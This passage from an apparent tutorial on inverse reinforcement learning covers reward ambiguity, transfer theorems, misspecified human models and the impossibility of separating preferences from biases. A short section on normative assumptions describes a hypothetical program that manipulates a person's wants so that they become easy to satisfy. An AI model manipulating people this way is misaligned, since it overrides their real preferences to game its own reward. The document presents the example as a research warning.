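The other change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. An expert chooses before knowing the outcome, so only the average reward over the possible next states affects the choice. The driver from the first section loses 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and has a 1% chance of doing so by keeping speed at a blind corner, an average loss of 10 points. A reward that takes 10 points for keeping speed, whether or not the car hits anyone, explains the driver's behaviour equally well. So does a reward that gives 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and takes 20.2 points for missing, because 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 20.2 is also about −10. A driver with this last reward wants to hit pedestrians and slows down only because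 a miss is so likely. This driver plans well, unlike the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, who also wanted to hit pedestrians but had to be a terrible planner.

Redistribution also covers steps that cannot happen. If an action never leads to some state, the reward for that step can be anything.

### How much each kind of expert gives away

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards produce the same policy for a Boltzmann-rational or MCE expert exactly when some combination of shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The economists Magnac and Thesmar had proved a version of this in 2002 for rewards that depend only on the state and the action, as Kang recounts in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026).

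This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer made the recordings. Both changes shift every policy's value by the same amount, so they preserve the ranking of policies. An agent that optimises any feasible reward in that environment does as well as one that optimises the true reward.

An expert who always acts optimally reveals much less about the reward than a Boltzmann-rational one. Suppose a junction has two roads, and the left one is better. A Boltzmann-rational driver sometimes takes the right one, and the frequency of this mistake shows how much worse it is. An optimal driver never takes it, whether the difference in reward is one point or a thousand. If a third road ends at an unfenced quay, the optimal driver avoids that too, so an observer can't tell which of the two untaken roads is dangerous and wouldn't know which to take if roadworks closed the left one.

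In Skalse and Abate's formal version, an observer can assign each state any value ψ(s) and then choose any reward R′ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when a is one of the expert's optimal actions in s. Every other action may fall short by any amount. Even this result assumes that the expert shows every optimal action. If an expert picks one of several equally good roads and keeps to it, the observer can't recover the full set of optimal policies, even for the old environment.

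### A perfect fit that contains only the behaviour

The following example shows how a harmless ambiguity becomes harmful. At junction J, a driver can turn left to L, where they later earn 2 points, or right to M, where they later earn 1. The turns themselves earn nothing. With no discounting and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational driver turns left with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%.

We can also define a reward as the natural logarithm of the expert's action probability. Turning left then earns log 0.73 = −0.31 and turning right earns log 0.27 = −1.31. At L and M the driver has only one way on, so driving on has probability 1 and earns log 1 = 0. The difference between the turns is still one point, so a driver with this reward also turns left 73% of the time, matching the expert exactly.

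Then the council re-routes the roads so that left leads to M and right leads to L.

| Total reward for the turn | Left, old roads | Right, old roads | Left, new roads | Right, new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fitted reward | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |

Turning right now scores higher under the true reward, but turning left still scores higher under the fitted one. An agent that maximises the fitted reward earns 1 point on every trip, the worst possible result.

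Shaping alone would not have caused this. On the old roads, the fitted reward equals the true one shaped with potentials of 2 at L, 1 at M and 2.31 at J. Those potentials are attached to places, so under shaping alone the reward for reaching L would have stayed with L when it moved to the other side of the junction. The fitted reward instead assigns −0.31 to turning left, wherever the turn leads. Redistribution permits this because a left turn never led to M on the old roads.

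*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the trick works for any MCE expert with α = 1. If the reward is log π(a|s), every state has the value log Σ exp(log π(a|s)) = log 1 = 0. The future then makes no difference to any choice, and the model's action probabilities are exp(log π(a|s)), the same as the expert's. The same construction works for a Boltzmann-rational expert who makes several decisions in a row if we subtract the log probability of the most likely action in each state from the reward.

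A reward that fits perfectly may therefore contain no more information than a copy of the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the form of IRL underlying both maximum causal entropy and GAIL solves the same problem as behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss when the program searches over log-probability rewards. This holds for a finite set of recordings as well as for unlimited data. Beyond behaviour cloning, IRL can add a restriction on which rewards the program considers, for instance to weighted sums of a few features. If the program may choose any reward, a better fit is no evidence that it has found the expert's motive.

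### How far apart feasible rewards can be

Measuring the damage requires a way to compare rewards, and comparing them number by number doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes no decision but moves the numbers a long way, while a very small reward and its exact opposite are numerically close. Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which applies to one choice of dynamics and discount factor. Its calculation has three steps:

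1. Among all rewards that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution, find the one whose squares have the smallest sum. Call it c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its length, the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters. (If c(R) is zero, all policies are equally good, and this step falls away.)
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

As a formula,

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert_2} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

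The distance d is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It also bounds regret from above and below. If an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high under R₂, its loss under R₁, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁, is at most a constant times d. For some such switches, the loss is at least a smaller constant times d. In the junction example, the distance between the true and fitted rewards is 0 on the old roads and 1 on the new ones.

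Skalse and Abate's transfer theorems show that the problem at the junction is general. They cover all three standard behavioural models and any behaviour the observer might have seen. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards whose distance in the new environment reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, the maximum of 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next.

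The corner example shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect. The reward that gives 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and deducts 20.2 for missing favours slowing when the risk is 1%. At a risk of 2%, it favours keeping speed by about 2 points, including the value of the time saved, while the true reward favours slowing by 18. With larger numbers, an even smaller change is enough. A reward of a million points for hitting someone and about −10,111 for missing also fits the 1% corner, but it favours keeping speed before the risk reaches 1.01%.

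Discounting works similarly. Suppose a driver with γ = 0.9 avoids a detour because entering it loses 5 points. Shaping can add 900 points for entering the detour and take away 1,000 at the next step. This driver discounts the later loss to 900, so the two cancel. An agent with γ = 0.89 discounts it to 890, so shaping adds a net 10 points to the detour. That outweighs the 5-point loss, and the agent takes the detour.

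These theorems are worst-case statements over all possible rewards. They prove that a disastrous reward is among the feasible ones, but leave open whether any real program would choose it. Few engineers would include a reward that gives a million points for a collision among a program's candidates. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidate rewards can remove some of the ambiguity. Two rewards that depend only on the state and the action cannot differ by redistribution alone, and two rewards that each give points for a single kind of step cannot differ by shaping. They also sketch a probabilistic version, in which the true reward is probably simple and the program is biased toward simple rewards. Such restrictions help only if the true reward also satisfies them.

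The junction example makes this less reassuring. Its fitted reward has small numbers and depends only on the state and the action, and a flexible program could easily find it. Shaping and redistribution can still act together under that restriction, as they do there. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. Two rewards each give 1 point on average for moving right. One could give 1 for any move that ends further right, and the other could give 2 for a diagonal slip to the right and −1 for a straight step. When the grid is no longer slippery, the first reward favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

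### Places the expert never goes

Perfect data also leave the reward completely undetermined in states the expert cannot reach, because rewards in those states have no effect on what the expert does. Boltzmann-rational and MCE experts try every action sooner or later, so they eventually visit every state the dynamics allow. But if every blind corner on the recorded roads has a sign, even unlimited recordings of those roads never show the driver at a blind corner without a sign, so they place no limit on the reward for speeding there.

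*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore claims to recover a reward only for the states and actions that the data cover. Engineers usually extend the reward to other states and actions by using shared features. If the reward is a weighted sum that includes speed near pedestrians, a weight learned on one street applies on every other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analysed rewards of this form without assuming that the expert covers every state. They measure errors in the weights by how sharply the training loss responds to them. By this measure, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. An error that doesn't affect the loss, such as a wrong division of weight between a corner and a sign that always occur together, is measured as zero.

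### Watching the same expert somewhere else

The most direct remedy is to record the expert in a second environment. Let x be the reward for turning left minus the reward for turning right, and let y be the later reward at L minus the later reward at M. On the old roads the driver turns left 73% of the time, so x + y = 1. On the new roads the driver turns right 73% of the time, so x − y = −1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the driver cares about the destination. A driver who only liked turning left would turn left 73% of the time on both sets of roads, which would give x = 1 and y = 0.

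The general case has the same form. For an MCE expert with α = 1, the reward in environment i satisfies

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_i(a\mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[V_i(s')\right]$$

The observer knows the policy π_i and the dynamics but not the values V_i. Since the reward on the left is the same in both environments, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. With 100 states and four actions, that gives 400 linear equations for 200 unknown values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that combining environments this way reduces the ambiguity. If the environments differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't change any decision. Rolland and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to several experts who share a reward, and gave a test on the dynamics that an engineer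 can use to check in advance whether the environments differ enough.

The remedy assumes that the expert wants the same things in both environments, and that the observer has the right behavioural model and the right dynamics for each. The observer must also wait for at least one change, with the expert still in control, before predicting the effect of others.

When the environment includes another decision-maker, the observer can sometimes create the change. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who patrol a reserve and a poacher who decides where to hunt. The follower's behaviour depends only on the follower's average reward against the leader's current policy. Suppose the rangers divide their time equally between a river and a forest. One poacher gains 2 points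 at an unguarded site and loses 2 at a guarded one. Another gains nothing at either site, guarded or not. Both average zero at each site, so both split their time evenly, and an observer can't distinguish them while this policy stays fixed. If the rangers all move to the river, the first poacher goes to the forest, while the second still splits time evenly.

In this example, a different patrol schedule would reveal the difference. But Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games, whichever single policy the leader uses, no method that only observes the responses to it can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with probability above one half, even with infinite data. Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy to get responses that are informative about the parts of the follower's reward that matter to the leader. After K rounds, the leader's loss compared with the best policy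 is at most roughly d/√K, where d is the number of features in the follower's reward. They also proved that no method can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K on the hardest games. In a simulated anti-poaching task, choosing policies this way improved both the recovered reward and the leader's results.

### Knowing one reward in advance

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an *anchor action*, which is an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. In Rust's model of bus maintenance it is replacing the engine, whose cost is on the invoice. Kang sets out the proof that this is enough. Write a₀ for the anchor action and take an MCE expert with α = 1. The policy and the known reward give one equation for each state:

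$$V(s) = r(s,a_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a_0\right] - \log \pi(a_0\mid s)$$

The only unknowns are the values V, and the equations have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The observer then substitutes these values into the earlier formula for r(s,a) to compute every other reward.

For example, suppose the driver at L or M can also stop and go home, and the observer knows that this is worth 0. The driver carries on 88% of the time at L and 73% of the time at M. The log odds of carrying on are therefore 2 and 1, which match the true later rewards. The observer can now account for these rewards when interpreting the driver's preference at the junction.

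Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because every policy the model allows has a reward that satisfies it. A false anchor therefore can't be detected from the data. At the original junction, with no option of stopping, suppose we assume that turning right and driving on from L or M are all worth 0. The equations then give turning left a reward of 1. These rewards fit the old roads perfectly but make the wrong prediction for the new ones, because driving on from L was really worth 2. An engineer who wants to use the reward elsewhere needs independent evidence that the anchor is true.

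*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* requires the observer to know only the average reward in each state over some known mix of actions, rather than the reward of any single action. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared could supply that average for each condition, if their doctors chose treatments the same way as the doctors under study. The method estimates the policy with an ordinary classifier and solves the equations for the values by regression. In an experiment with 20 actions, the method used a separate sample of outcomes as well as the recorded behaviour, and recovered the reward more accurately than anchor-action methods that used only the behaviour.

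### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another assumption is that the expert cares about states and has no preference between actions as such. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), builds this into a method like GAIL. A classifier again tries to tell the expert's steps from the copy's, but its score must take the form

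$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

where g is meant to become the reward and h to absorb any shaping. The classifier's probability that a step came from the expert is $e^{f}/(e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s))$, where π is the copy's policy. As in GAIL, a perfect match leaves this probability at one half, so f must equal log π(a|s). Training therefore ends at the log-probability reward again, and success depends on whether g and h divide it correctly.

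At the junction they do. Both turns start from J, so they share the same g(J) and h(J). The one-point difference between them can therefore come only from h, which must be one point higher at L than at M. Driving on from either place has a log-probability of 0, so g must also be one point higher at L. When the destinations swap places, g favours turning right.

Kang proves that g equals the true reward, apart from a constant, under four conditions, and shows that the ambiguity can return if any of them fails. First, the true reward must depend only on the state. Second, the dynamics must be deterministic. Third, the copy must match the expert exactly, with a classifier flexible enough to express the answer. Fourth, every state must be reachable in one step from some state, possibly itself, and a chain of states must connect any two states, such that both members of each neighbouring pair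 in the chain can be reached in one step from the same state.

An ordinary loop violates that condition. Suppose a driver at J can go to L or M, both of which lead back to J, and the true rewards are 0 at J, 2 at L and 1 at M, with γ = 0.9. Rewards of 10, −7 and −8 produce the same driving, because every trip around the loop passes through J. If the driver is later allowed to wait at J, waiting earns nothing under the true rewards, but an agent with the second set earns 10 per step by waiting and never leaves. If the original recordings had included the option of waiting, J, L and M could all have followed J, and the rewards would have been known up to a constant.

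Random outcomes cause a different problem. On an icy road, f depends on where the car ends up, but the expert's action probability does not, so the two may never match. Kang notes that later methods replace h(s′) with its average over the possible next states. This removes the mismatch, but identifying the reward still requires actions whose possible outcomes differ in enough ways.

To test whether their learned rewards transferred, Fu, Luo and Levine moved the barrier in a simulated maze and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Rewards that depended only on the state led to successful behaviour in the changed maze and got the disabled robot moving, though less well than the true reward did. The same method failed both tests when the reward could also depend on the action. The designers knew that the true goal in these tasks depended mostly on where the agent ended up. A driver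 who dislikes turning across traffic has a reward that depends on the action, and a state-only method would mistake this for a dislike of the places those turns lead to.

### Predictions that do not need the true reward

No remedy is needed for comparing policies when the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every feasible reward then gives the same difference in value between any two policies. At the old junction, always turning left beats always turning right by one point under both the true reward (2 − 1) and the fitted one (−0.31 + 1.31). An engineer can therefore use either reward to find out which of two driving programs the expert would prefer on the recorded roads.

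It is also safe to predict the effects of some changes, such as a toll of 2 points on the left turn. With the toll, left is worth 0 and right is worth 1 under the true reward, and they are worth −2.31 and −1.31 under the fitted reward. Both rewards predict that the driver will turn right 73% of the time. The toll adds the same amount to every feasible reward, so the differences between them remain pure shaping and redistribution. But the engineer needs to know how many points the driver would give up to avoid the toll.

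The prediction also holds if a road is closed, since that is like charging an enormous toll, provided the expert was Boltzmann-rational or MCE and had sometimes taken the other roads. Re-routing a road is harder, because the same turn then leads somewhere else. An agent that cannot determine which feasible reward is right could also weigh several of them together. A later section covers this approach.

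## Theorems on a fallible expert: when the model of the person is wrong

The theorems in the last section assume that the observer knows exactly how the expert turns wishes into actions. Nobody has such a model of people, and Skalse and Abate note that a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Any model of a human expert is therefore wrong somewhere, and more recordings of the expert may only make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

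### Which acts are mistakes

In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it remains wide open, even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

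The table doesn't show which entries are mistakes. It would predict perfectly that the driver from the earlier sections keeps speed at one blind corner in ten, but it wouldn't show whether that is a slip or good judgement. Researchers usually prefer the model that predicts best, but predicting the driver perfectly only makes it possible to copy the driver. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". A program meant to drive better than the driver has to discard some of the driver's behaviour, and it can identify which part only with a model of the driver's errors.

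The error models in use are simple, such as random noise that favours better actions. Christiano doubts that people are rational agents plus noise. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them. Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, but not for tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

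Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined circumstances. Most of us still would not want a machine to offer him cigarettes. Our knowledge of addiction leads us to prefer the theory that he is addicted, and more observations of Bob would not supply that knowledge.

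### Confident and wrong

A wrong model can also produce firm conclusions from ordinary data. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last. The work costs her 1 point, finishing earns her an unknown reward, and each day of delay reduces that reward very slightly. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. The IRL program assumed that Alice was rational with some random noise, so after six days it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the program could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour.

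A second program allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring, because someone who discounts this way can care about the result and still put off the work. Suppose finishing is worth 5 points and the effort is worth −1, the reward arrives three days after the work, and Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.5. Tomorrow looks better every day, so she puts the work off eight times, until the deadline, when the only alternative is to get nothing.

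Long plans make such errors harder to notice. If someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99% of the days correctly. A theory that includes the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong can easily be less accurate. An observer who selects models by their accuracy would choose the first theory, and would expect the person to ignore a shortcut to the goal. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the few predictions that depend closely on the reward, such as what happens on day 100.

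The observer can also be wrong about what the expert was able to do. If a driver's brakes fail and the observer assumes they worked, the observer will conclude that the driver chose not to stop.

### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's wishes from their errors, so we can't fix a wrong error model by learning both together from behaviour. They divide a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner covers everything that turns wants into behaviour, including skill, habit and bias. The observer knows the policy π and the dynamics perfectly, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

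The theorem is that for every reward R there is a planner p with p(R) = π, so the observed behaviour rules out no reward. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

Some of the pairs that fit are very simple. For example, if a driver always slows at blind corners, one such pair has a reward R_π that gives 1 point for doing whatever this driver would do and 0 for anything else.

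| Planner | Reward | Why the driver slows |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | Slowing earns 1 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Slowing loses 1 |
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | No reason |
| Plans sensibly, with some human weaknesses | A large penalty for hitting pedestrians | Slowing avoids the penalty |

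We would accept only the explanation in the last row. The first row resembles the log-probability reward from the previous section, which also fitted the behaviour perfectly but contained no information beyond it.

That section's most direct remedy, a second environment, doesn't help here. In the junction example, observing the driver again after the council re-routed the roads showed that the driver cared about reaching place L. But a driver who wants to avoid L would also head there 73% of the time on both sets of roads if they favoured worse options over better ones, with the usual probabilities reversed.

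### How badly an observer could do

Since every reward remains possible, the observer might look for a policy that is tolerable under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. Write V_R(π) for the total reward that a policy π expects to earn under R. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the total, so the best policy under −R is the worst under R. The regrets of π under the two rewards therefore add up to a fixed amount:

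$$\left[\max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi)\right] + \left[V_R(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} V_R(\pi')\right] = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} V_R(\pi')$$

The first bracket is the regret if the true reward is R, and the second is the regret if it is −R. At least one of them is half the right-hand side or more. Choosing the R that maximizes the right-hand side shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half that maximum.

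For a single choice between left and right, with rewards between −1 and 1, always turning left could lose 2 points, while tossing a coin loses at most 1 point on average. That is the best possible guarantee, and it doesn't require observing the expert.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists constantly face this kind of problem and usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a later version of the paper, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this preference fails here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

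Applying the planner to the reward generates the driver's policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The pairs in the first three rows of the table are hardly any longer than that description, because each adds only a few lines of code to the policy, such as an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. They are therefore always among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation gives another pair that fits, and its length differs by little more than two minus signs.

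This is proved for any programming language in which those few lines really are short, but the proof doesn't show that the sensible explanation loses. The driver's real goals might still give the shortest description of the driver, and if each extra bit halves a theory's plausibility, being 20 bits shorter would make that description about a million times more plausible. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the real goals don't give the shortest description, because a sensible pair has to specify how far people fall short of their goals in every situation. For example, in one experiment on *anchoring*, the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the first three rows, by contrast, the gap between what the person does and what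 the reward recommends is the same at every step.

They also argue that much of this detail is not in the behaviour. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who writes a sensible account of the driver therefore adds information about the writer's own culture and history. These arguments have to be informal, since a precise definition of "sensible" would nearly solve the problem.

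### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which favour one pair over another even though both predict the same behaviour, and so cannot be learned from observation. Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, says "I'm such an idiot" and blushes. We can infer a good deal about what the contestant wanted if we assume that embarrassment is a sign of having failed at something one cared about, but nothing from the behaviour alone. With that assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that embarrassment means much the same thing on most occasions.

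Such assumptions need care, because a program that treated embarrassment as the thing to avoid might keep people away from spelling bees. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a program that has almost learned the right reward. Suppose it can either leave a person alone, which is worth 10 points by the person's original reward, or manipulate the person into wanting something easy to supply. The manipulation is worth 9.95 points by the original reward and 100 by the new one. If the program gives a 1% probability to the theory that the new want is genuine, manipulation scores 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.95 = 10.85, and the program chooses it. Someone therefore has to specify which changes in a person's wants the program should count.

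One objection to the theorem is that people infer one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. The problem then looks less hopeless, because workable assumptions evidently exist. But people who agree about someone's motives could still all be making the same mistake.

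Another reply is that programs have already inferred biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment by Evans and colleagues that did so with decent results, but it considered only six planners, all more or less sensible, and much of its success came from that restriction. They are less hopeful about resource rationality, the idea from the first section that errors reflect a sensible use of limited time and attention, because they think it is extremely difficult to apply in practice. It could also treat a bias as rational for the environment people evolved in, which would mean assuming that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

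Fairly modest assumptions exclude the strange rows of the table. If we assume the driver chooses the better action more often than the worse one, we can rule out the planner that always picks the lowest reward. If we assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed near pedestrians, we can usually rule out R_π too, because it needs a separate entry for every situation. Most IRL programs already make similar assumptions, but these are never exactly right, so we need to know how wrong they can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

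### How much error each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined this for the three standard behavioural models. Let g be the way the expert really turns a reward into a policy, and f the way the observer thinks it happens. The observer sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and settles on a reward R_h that would explain it:

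$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The model f is robust to the error if R_h is always close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate used two standards of closeness. The weaker requires R_h and R* to have the same optimal policies in the environment where the observer watched the expert, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if the optimal policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
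|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are always the likeliest and no action has zero probability | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong α |

The optimality model fails because it treats every action the expert takes as a best action, so one mistake is enough to mislead it. By the stronger standard, it would fail even if the expert were optimal, because an optimal expert never shows how the options it doesn't choose compare with one another.

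The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust. Suppose a driver at a junction takes the best road half the time, a road ending at an unfenced quay 30% of the time, and the second-best road 20% of the time. No value of β describes this driver correctly, yet the observer still learns which road is best. But the observer wrongly concludes that the road to the quay is second best, which becomes dangerous if roadworks close the best road. The model fails completely when the expert takes the worse action more often, as Alice did on eight days out of nine.

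A wrong β is harmless only if the observer is free to rescale the whole reward, because the error then just multiplies it by a constant. In the first section's example, the scale was fixed because the observer knew what two seconds were worth to the driver. Assuming β = 0.5 instead of 0.1 therefore reduced the inferred penalty for hitting a pedestrian from 1,000 points to 360. At a corner with a 0.3% risk, slowing is better by 1 point under the true reward, but keeping speed is better by 0.92 points under the inferred one.

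### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

None of the three models is robust to an error in the dynamics or the discount factor. Suppose the risk of hitting a pedestrian at a corner is 1%, but the driver believes it is 0.1%. The driver then expects keeping speed to be worth 2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 point, and usually does it. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the real risk will mistake this false belief for a lack of concern for pedestrians, because solving 2 − 0.01P = 1 gives a penalty P of 100 instead of 1,000.

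On the old road, the error is easy to miss because a program that plans with a 1% risk and a penalty of 100 keeps its speed at the corner, as the driver usually does. If someone puts up a sign that gives the true risk, the driver slows down but the program does not.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small error in the dynamics or the discount factor does not always lead to a similar ranking of policies. Their 2023 work had required exact agreement and presumed that the ranking would be similar. In 2024 they measured how far the inferred reward is from the true one using STARC, the distance from the last section, which runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. However small the error in the dynamics or the discount factor, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which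 is about the distance between two unrelated rewards. For the discount factor, this result requires only that actions affect what happens next.

The mechanism is the one that made transfer difficult. Suppose an action earns a points if the car hits someone and b points if it misses. Let the average be m when the risk is p, and X when the risk is q. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$a - b = \frac{m - X}{p - q}$$

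This equation has a solution for any m and X as long as p and q differ. With p = 1% and q = 1.01%, a gap of 200,000 points between hitting and missing changes an average of −10 to +10. So two rewards can produce identical behaviour in a driver who believes one figure but opposite actions in a program that uses the other.

The figure of 0.5 arises in much the same way as the half in Armstrong and Mindermann's bound. If two possible true rewards are a distance of 1 apart and lead to the same behaviour, the observer must choose the same answer for both, and that answer is at least 0.5 from one of them.

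Potential shaping does the same when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, as it did in the last section when the discount factor changed. This matters in practice because engineers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. No value of γ would fit Alice, because she doesn't discount by a constant factor. Whether a similar theorem holds for models of people like her is an open question.

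### Small errors in the behaviour itself

Skalse and Abate's third 2024 result covers any small difference between the behaviour the model predicts and the behaviour the observer sees, such as one caused by a subtle bias or too few recordings. They proved that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, can guarantee any STARC distance below 1, however small the difference.

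The proof depends on an expert who is nearly indifferent between the options. Suppose one driver values turning left 0.02 points more than turning right, and another values it 0.02 points less. With β = 1, the first turns left 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%. A thousand recordings would not be enough to tell them apart reliably, because chance alone shifts the observed share by about 1.6 percentage points. But the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1.

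Skalse and Abate concede that this example is not too worrying by itself, since few experts have rewards so close to zero. They then show that requiring the reward to have a certain size, measured by the sum of its squares, doesn't remove the problem. Adding 100 points to every step makes the rewards large without changing how either driver behaves. To exclude the example, we would need to set a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects behaviour, after removing the contributions of shaping and redistribution.

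The loss from this mistake is also small in absolute terms. A program loses 0.02 points each time it turns the wrong way at this junction. This counts as a total failure under STARC because the loss is measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also tiny here. If the same road also had a corner where the driver feared a 1,000-point accident, an error about the junction would hardly affect the distance. The theorems on dynamics and discounting are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on the expert being indifferent.

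### A bound that shrinks with the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they began with a negative theorem. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the weights of its features. The observer picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They proved that when actions are continuous, the squared error in θ can exceed half its largest possible value even if the expert differs from the model by only an arbitrarily small amount in every state and for every reward.

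Their construction starts from the recordings. Suppose a recording shows a steering angle of 3.217 degrees, and that drivers who want to hit pedestrians, and only those drivers, very strongly prefer angles between 3.2169 and 3.2171. Because the range is so narrow, their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. Yet the recorded angle is strong evidence of that motive, and an observer who uses the ordinary model misses it. The example works only because we designed the quirk after seeing the data, and Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

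Their positive theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the true parameters θ* are the only ones that fit best. The second is *strong log-concavity*, which means that as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards by at least some amount c > 0. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's real choices and those the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states the expert visits. This is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If θ̃ are the inferred parameters, then on average

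$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert_2^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let L(θ) be the model's average prediction penalty, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's action. No predictor can get the average penalty below a certain floor, and L(θ*) is exactly D above that floor, so L(θ̃) is at most D lower than L(θ*). L is lowest at θ̃ and curves upwards by at least c, so at θ*, a distance e away, it is at least ce²/2 higher. Therefore ce²/2 is at most D, which is the bound.

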